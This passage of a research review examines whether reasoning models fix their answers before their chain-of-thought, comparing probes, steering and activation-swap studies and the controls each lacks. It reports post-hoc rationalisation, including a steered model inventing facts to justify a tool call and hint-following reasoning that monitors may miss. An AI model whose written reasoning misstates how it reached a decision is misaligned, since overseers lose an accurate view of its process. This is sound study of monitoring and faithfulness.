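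*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) provides a template for the swap version. The researchers save states from a model's step-by-step solution to a GSM8K problem. They then ask the model for a direct answer and, in a single layer, replace the state at the last prompt token with a saved one. The prompt and the decoding stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the inserted state. A test of commitment would have to take the saved state from the last prompt token of another question instead of from the reasoning.

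The closest published example of stopping the vector early is in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which steers models with emotions such as sadness while they make risky choices. For Qwen3-4B, it compares steering all generated tokens with steering only the reasoning. The two gave broadly similar results in several tasks, which suggests that much of the effect passed through the reasoning. This doesn't show that the choice was fixed before the reasoning, because the reasoning may have named the choice before the steering stopped. The vector also did not come from a probe of an early answer.

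An edit to the last prompt token could also miss an early answer held elsewhere, since later tokens can attend to the question directly. Zahedi and colleagues' swaps worked at the city's name but hardly ever at the end of the prompt. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) swaps activations between two versions of a prompt and measures how much of the difference in the model's output distribution this recovers. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, swapping the tokens of the question recovered 11.3%, and adding a set of filler tokens raised this to 19.3%. Across the paper's swaps on two models, the recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times that from random tokens. An edit can therefore recover clearly more than its control and still leave most of the difference unexplained.

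### Steering a decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues applied steering to two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, such as functions for checking the weather, and decided whether to call one. A logistic regression on the model's state before reasoning predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The researchers then computed the difference between the average "tool" and "no tool" states at that point. They added or subtracted this difference both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text.

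For each direction, they tested 100 requests that they had used neither for training the probe nor for computing the vector. At the highest strength, the share of decisions that changed was:

| Model | Benchmark | α | Call to no call | No call to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

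(Another table in the paper lists 45 changes instead of 49 for the first row.) A vector from an unrelated true/false task, with similar activation norms, changed no decisions. It is a better control than random noise because it separates two meaningful groups of states. But the main experiment edited the model's processing of the prompt as well as its generation, and the researchers mention only generation for this control, so the two may not match.

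Adding the vector also doesn't rule out surface features. For example, some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, which makes a call pointless. The vector may therefore partly encode whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, and adding it may change how the model interprets the prompt before it makes a decision. Adding a direction learned from the tool list alone would test this.

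Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models encode decisions before reasoning and often rationalise decisions changed by steering. In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it cannot play music. After steering, it reasons that setting the volume must be the right action and sets it to 100. Two other language models classified Qwen3-4B's flips from "no call" to "call" on When2Call. They agreed on 58 flips, of which 53 relied on invented facts, values or intentions.

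Some of the paper's results fit at least as well with the vector acting through the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off in all four comparisons at the highest strength. On When2Call, the vector induced a call in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. Switching the reasoning off should make less difference if it only justified a decision that the early state had already fixed. Reasoning gives the vector more tokens to act on and the model more chances to write something that changes its decision. The vector may also fit the model's states better in reasoning mode.

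The decisions that flipped were probably closer than the others to begin with. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on average for requests that later flipped than for those that didn't. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 420 and 158 tokens when the researchers steered towards a tool call. A direction that mostly changes close decisions may influence the outcome without determining it.

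### A score for each option

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, finds a possible early answer at a different place in the prompt. In three model families, a "correctness direction" at the end of each option, including the delimiter after it, reflects whether the model considers that option correct. When the researchers steer the model with this direction, it writes reasoning that supports the option they chose. Such post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

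Editing the options is closer to editing an early answer than adding a vector throughout the text is. But the model may not normally choose its answer from the scores on the options' last tokens. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that these scores cannot be the mechanism in every case. If the options come before the question, for example, the model cannot yet know which one is right when it processes them. The post also reports that an analysis of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, points to a similar mechanism whether or not such scores could work. So a successful intervention shows that the model can use a direction, but its ordinary answers may depend on a different one.

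### Changing the next word but not the answer

Han and colleagues swapped states during the reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B on their DecisionDepth puzzles. At layer 20, they took the state just before the model mentioned a candidate, here called B. They replaced it with the state from before its mention of another candidate, C, in the same text. The controls show how much depends on the inserted state:

| Inserted state | Next mention is C | Next mention is B |
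|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| The same state (identity swap) | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| State before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| State from a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| State before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap controlled which name the model wrote next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an edit (one or two puzzles out of 397). A state can therefore strongly affect the next words without much affecting the answer, which is another reason to check both. The noise control had almost no effect, whereas a real state from a random position prevented the mention of B in nearly half of the cases. A steering experiment that uses only random vectors as controls may similarly underestimate the effect of an ordinary but irrelevant state.

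Han and colleagues call the swap exploratory. They consider the 70% close to expected, because any state just before a name has to carry what the model needs to write that name. They also didn't decide in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as negligible. The model solves nearly all of these puzzles, so it may recover easily from one misplaced name. The swap also took place partway through the text, so it doesn't test the state before the model starts reasoning.

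### When an intervention changes nothing

In the same study, Han and colleagues tried to steer the model by pushing its states in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. Each push was 0.4 times as long as the state itself. They first tried this where the model was about to write its final answer, since a method that cannot change the answer there cannot be expected to do so earlier. It changed none of 400 answers. The same method changed the next token at 20 of 400 earlier positions, so the code was having some effect. They had decided in advance to call the experiment uninterpretable if the final-answer test failed, and they drew no conclusion about whether the model had decided.

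Cox and colleagues found a contrary case in GPT-OSS 20B. On Anachronisms, the probe's AUROC before the reasoning exceeds 0.9, but steering changes barely more answers than the random vectors do. They suggest that reasoning models' answers may depend less on the early direction and more on the text. If so, a probe can decode the model's answer accurately even though the model isn't committed to it.

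The steering method could also explain the failure on Anachronisms. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and they say this design needs a different steering technique. The failure would be more informative if steering GPT-OSS 20B at the answer itself succeeded, as in Han and colleagues' check.

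*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that reason in vectors before they write. It separates three questions: whether the states represent the information, whether an edit changes that representation, and whether the change controls the output. In its experiments, the information remained decodable, but steering the vectors had little effect on the text that followed.

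The result also depends on the layer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), swapping the representation of a written reasoning step changed Qwen3-4B's answers in early and middle layers, but the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, so a test at layer 24 alone would have missed it. Choosing the layer with the best probe score, as Cox and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the model still uses the information there.

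In that study, editing the text of a step also changed more answers than swapping its representation at layer 8. On the same questions, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after the swap. The paper concludes that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps. But a swap at a single layer may leave copies of the original information in place and so understate that reliance.

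An edit that fails to change the answer is informative once the same method has worked where an effect is expected. Suppose steering at the answer line flips 80% of answers, and a probe confirms that an edit at the last prompt token changes the state as intended. If that edit flips none of 400 answers, its true flip rate is probably below about 0.75%. The researcher could then rule out a large effect of that direction at that layer, token and strength, but the model might still hold an early answer in another direction or at other tokens.

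## Checking published claims of early commitment against the controls

Even when steering changes a model's answers, the probe that supplied the direction may have learned little more than the question's wording. A reader who wants to judge a paper on early commitment therefore has to check several controls separately:

- Label and majority baseline: the probe predicts the model's final answer, and the researchers compare its score with the most common answer or use a metric with a fixed chance level, such as AUROC.
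- Leak-free split: related questions stay on the same side of the split, and the researchers choose the layer without looking at test scores.
- Question-only baseline: a classifier predicts the same label from the text alone.
- Probe control: a control task or an untrained model shows how much the probe could learn by itself. Shuffled labels alone count as "partly".
- Sensitivity check: the probe finds a signal that is known to be present at the same position. A known signal at a later position counts as "partly".
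- Disagreement items: the researchers look separately at questions where the final answer differs from the gold answer or the direct answer.
- Intervention: the researchers edit the activations and compare the result with a control edit. Editing only the text counts as "partly", and so does an edit that failed its own check.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) probes models as they solve generated arithmetic problems. The table compares it with six other studies. "Not found" means that the paper does not appear to describe the control. The researchers may still have run it, and the appendices or code may show whether they did.

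| Study | Label and majority baseline | Leak-free split | Question-only baseline | Probe control | Sensitivity check | Disagreement items | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Reported | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Reported |
| Boppana and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Why2Speak* | Reported | Partly | Reported | Partly | Reported | Not found | Partly |
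| Han and colleagues | Reported | Reported | Partly | Reported | Reported | Reported | Partly |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Reported | Partly | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found | Reported |
| Kudo and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | Reported |
| Jo | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found |

The same mark can stand for a harmless gap or a serious one, as the column on splits shows. Boppana and colleagues report the layer with the best test accuracy, and they seem to have chosen the probe's training settings by test accuracy too. This can inflate a score by a few points, but not from 28% to 88%. They also applied their DeepSeek-R1 probe, trained on MMLU, to GPQA-Diamond without retraining. Averaged over the whole text, it predicted the final answer 67.8% of the time, which near-copies of training questions can hardly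 explain.

The gap is more worrying in the study of tool use. For their BFCL benchmark, Esakkiraja and colleagues combined two existing sets of requests. In the first, none of the available tools fits the request, while in the second, a tool can handle it easily. A model that usually decides correctly will mostly call a tool on the second set and not on the first. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising which set a request comes from, for example by its style. Cross-validation does not prevent this, because both sets appear in every fold. A text classifier trained on the same labels would show how serious the problem is.

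### Arithmetic with random numbers

A typical problem from Kudo and colleagues is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The problems come in five formats, and only the letters, digits and signs vary within each. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value as a digit from 0 to 9. They trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000, and no sum such as 1 + 2 appeared in both sets. They used the correct value as the label rather than the model's own answer, but this makes little difference because the models solved nearly all the problems.

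Random numbers remove most wording cues. All problems in a format have the same length and the same order of equations, so neither can predict the answer, and a randomly chosen letter carries no information about a value. The digits and signs remain as cues. Every value must be a single digit, so an equation that begins "7 +" can only equal 7, 8 or 9. There are 110 ways to add or subtract two digits with a result from 0 to 9, and each result comes up 11 times. If all 110 are equally common, blind guessing is right 10% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the first digit and the sign can be right 18% of the time.

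For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes at the best position and layer gave these results for the values needed to answer the question:

| Calculation steps needed | Accuracy before the reasoning | Accuracy during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the problem states the value) | 100% | 100% |
| One | 36–51% | 100% |
| Two | 17–23% | 95–100% |
| Three | 18% | 100% |

Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed once a probe reaches 90% accuracy. Before the reasoning, only values stated in the problem met this threshold, and values that needed even a single addition did not. They also tested nine models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on one of the formats. For a value that needs one step, probe accuracy before the reasoning ranged from 29% to 67%.

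A score of about 50% might suggest that the model had started the calculation, but a linear probe can do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose the state stores the two digits as quantities $a$ and $b$. The probe can pick the digit $k$ closest to their sum by giving each digit the score

$$s_k=2k(a+b)-k^2.$$

This works because $-(k-a-b)^2$ differs from $s_k$ only by a term that is the same for every $k$. A linear probe with access to $a$, $b$ and the sign cannot switch to subtraction when the sign changes, because that would require multiplying the sign by $b$. But a probe that always added would still be right on the 55 sums and the 10 differences where the second digit is 0, which make up 59% of the 110 expressions. Eight of the nine models scored lower than that. The middling scores are therefore compatible with a state that contains only the two digits.

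For the two-step value in the same format, five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%. Their probes probably all defaulted to the same simple guess, such as the most common digit in the test set, which a majority baseline could confirm. The main conclusion holds either way, because 17.8% is far too low to indicate a solved problem.

One format includes a sum that isn't needed to answer the question. Its value never became easy to decode, and Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model efficiently skips it. But before the reasoning, the probe's accuracy was 44% for this value and 48% for a one-step value that is needed in the same problems, so the model seems to treat the two much alike until it starts writing.

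The high probe scores during the reasoning are limited evidence that the model relies on its reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on each calculated value first passed 90% in the equation where the model writes that value down, so the probe may have detected the digit about to appear, as happened with the next name in Han and colleagues' puzzles. The interventions are better evidence. Once the model had written the reasoning, editing its internal states at that text could change the final answer, but editing them at the problem could not. Kudo and colleagues tentatively conclude from this result that the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. Their conclusion may hold only for their prompts, which contain three solved examples with every step written out, so the model has little need to calculate earlier.

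### Reading activations by asking questions

For the car-wash question, Jo used an activation oracle instead of training a probe. The oracle is a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into it. Jo gave it Qwen3-8B's states from layer 18 of 36. For the positive control, the states came from the passage where Qwen3-8B recommends walking, so a working oracle should have detected "walk".

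How often the reading was right depended on the question, even though the activations were the same each time. "What answer is this model going to give?" produced the right reading in 2 of 16 runs, "What is the model recommending?" in 7, and "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" in 11. Before comparing the wordings, Jo had set the minimum for a pass at about 10 of 16.

If Jo had asked only the first question, the earlier states would have appeared to contain no answer, whether or not they did. A negative result therefore means little unless the same wording has passed a positive control. Suppose that the oracle reads "walk" in a share $s$ of the states that contain this answer and in a share $f$ of the states that do not. If a proportion $\pi$ of states contain it, the expected share of "walk" readings is

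$$r=\pi s+(1-\pi)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

When $s$ is close to $f$, the readings hardly depend on $\pi$, so even many runs give a poor estimate of $\pi$. For the third question, the positive control gives $s$ = 11/16, or 69%. To estimate $f$, Jo applied the oracle to unrelated prompts on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. It answered "walk" in 4 of 23 cases and "drive" in the other 19, so $f$ is about 17%. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", which would put $\pi$ at 88%. This estimate is rough, because with 16 runs the 95% interval for $s$ alone is 41% to 89%.

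The unrelated prompts also show that when the question names the options, the oracle picks one even if the activations contain no evidence. It usually picks "drive", so only a "walk" reading is informative.

Only Jo's earliest position, at the start of the reply, can provide evidence of an answer formed before the reasoning. The oracle read "walk" there in 6 of the 16 runs, compared with 4 of 23 for the unrelated prompts (one-sided exact test, p of about 0.15). This p-value overstates the evidence, because the 16 runs came from only four combinations of prompt and reasoning mode. Runs from the same combination share a pre-reasoning state, so there are at most four independent readings. Six "walk" readings also mean that some runs with the same prompt and mode got different readings, so the oracle's input at this position probably included the first few words of the reply.

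The oracle may also have picked up nearby words. It read "walk" in five of the eight cases where the inserted passage mentioned driving but not walking, so it was not simply repeating the inserted words. But it read "walk" in 12 of the 13 cases where the surrounding text mentioned only walking. Nearly every run also ends in a recommendation to walk, so results from a single question cannot distinguish an early answer from a general association between short distances and walking.

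Jo also describes a labeling mistake that other researchers could easily make. In the first experiment, most of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from limiting replies to 1,024 tokens. The share of wrong recommendations fell to between 45% and 95%, depending on the prompt, but 31 of the 35 replies without a recommendation had run out of tokens in the middle of the reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the share was between 85% and 100%.

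### Detecting a hint or a decision to follow it

Some experiments put a hint in the prompt, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B", and look for reasoning that merely justifies the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin do this in *Catching rationalization in the act*. According to Jo, their probes detect such reasoning from the activations before the model writes anything, and do at least as well as monitors that read the full reasoning text. The comparison is fair only if the monitors also see the hint.

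The pre-reasoning state comes after the hint, so a probe may detect the hint itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts contain a hint and the model follows it in 300 cases. The probe has to distinguish these 300 from the other 700. A probe that detects only whether there is a hint ranks the 300 above the 500 prompts without one and ties them with the 200 where the model ignored it. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (500 + 100)/700, or 0.86. Testing it only on prompts with a hint lowers its AUROC to 0.5.

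Restricting the test to prompts with a hint still leaves other explanations. The model may follow hints mainly on hard questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting difficulty. A text classifier trained on the same prompts would help to measure this. The researcher also needs the model's answer to each question without the hint, because a model that would have chosen B anyway may not have followed a hint towards B.

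A stricter control is to train a probe for the final answer on prompts without hints, then test it on prompts with hints that point to a different option from the one the model would otherwise choose. The possible explanations predict different results:

| What the probe detects | When the model follows the hint | When the model keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hinted option | Hinted option | Hinted option |
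| The answer the model would give without the hint | Own answer | Own answer |
| The answer the model will give | Hinted option | Own answer |

The researcher needs both kinds of case because each of the first two explanations predicts the correct final answer in one of the columns. If the probe succeeds in both, it has detected more than the hint. But its predictions may depend on the relative strength of the hint and the model's own leaning, so this would still not show that the model had decided.

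### What each study supports

How much a missing control matters depends on the result. When a probe succeeds, the researcher needs a question-only baseline to check whether wording cues helped it. She needs a sensitivity check only when the probe finds nothing, and in that case she can skip the baseline because wording cues have not helped the probe.

For problems with two or more steps, Kudo and colleagues' results count against even the weakest claim, that the answer can be decoded before the reasoning. The lack of a text classifier hardly matters here. A planted signal would be a more useful control, because the model could represent a calculated value in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probe decoded some values perfectly, but this only partly tests whether it can read calculated values, since those digits appear in the prompt.

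Han and colleagues also find no decodable answer before the reasoning. Their MMLU result is better supported than their DecisionDepth result because on MMLU they planted a signal at the same position. They leave open whether any of their models is committed to its answer.

For the unmodified model in *Why2Speak*, the probe weakly predicts the decision before the reasoning starts, but the wording of the short excerpts predicts it about as well. Editing the activations would add little, because there is no clear early decision to test. *Why2Speak* edits the reasoning text instead. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, but replacing the removed text with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect of cutting therefore comes from disrupting the format, and the content of the reasoning has only a modest effect. For the fine-tuned classifier that answers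 without reasoning, the probe predicts the decision much better than the wording does.

Jo's results suggest that "walk" is often decodable shortly before the model recommends it, when the reply already contains some reasoning. They do not establish any of the four claims about the model's state before it reasons.

Cox and colleagues show convincingly that the final answers of five instruction-tuned models can be decoded before the models reason. They did not run a control task, which is a minor gap for such a simple probe, but they also did not include a question-only baseline, which probably matters a good deal on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry. The substitution test is also evidence against firm commitment on Anachronisms.

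Boppana and colleagues also stopped DeepSeek-R1 at various points in its reasoning on MMLU questions and made it answer immediately. From the start, these forced answers usually matched its final answer. When the probe and the forced answer disagreed early in the text, the forced answer matched the final answer more often than the probe did. The model can therefore usually reach its final answer with little or no reasoning text, and this conclusion does not depend on the missing question-only baseline. The result does not prove that the model had already computed the answer when it was interrupted, because it still does some processing afterward. The baseline matters more for the finding that a probe can predict the answer while the model is still reading the question.

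Boppana and colleagues also use their probe to end the reasoning early. Stopping when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and preserved 97% of the model's accuracy. Stopping early requires only that the answer be decodable, so a probe that relied on the question's wording would work just as well, as long as new questions contained the same cues.

Esakkiraja and colleagues show that a model's decision to use a tool can be decoded before it reasons, and that their steering vector can change that decision. The lack of a question-only baseline is probably a serious gap because of how the BFCL benchmark is built. Their probes also suggest that the decision is less settled than the initial score implies. Probe accuracy fell early, about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and returned to almost 100% by the end. The first and last readings agreed in more than 80% of cases,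 so the reading may have changed in almost a fifth. The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, so some of these changes may be probe errors.
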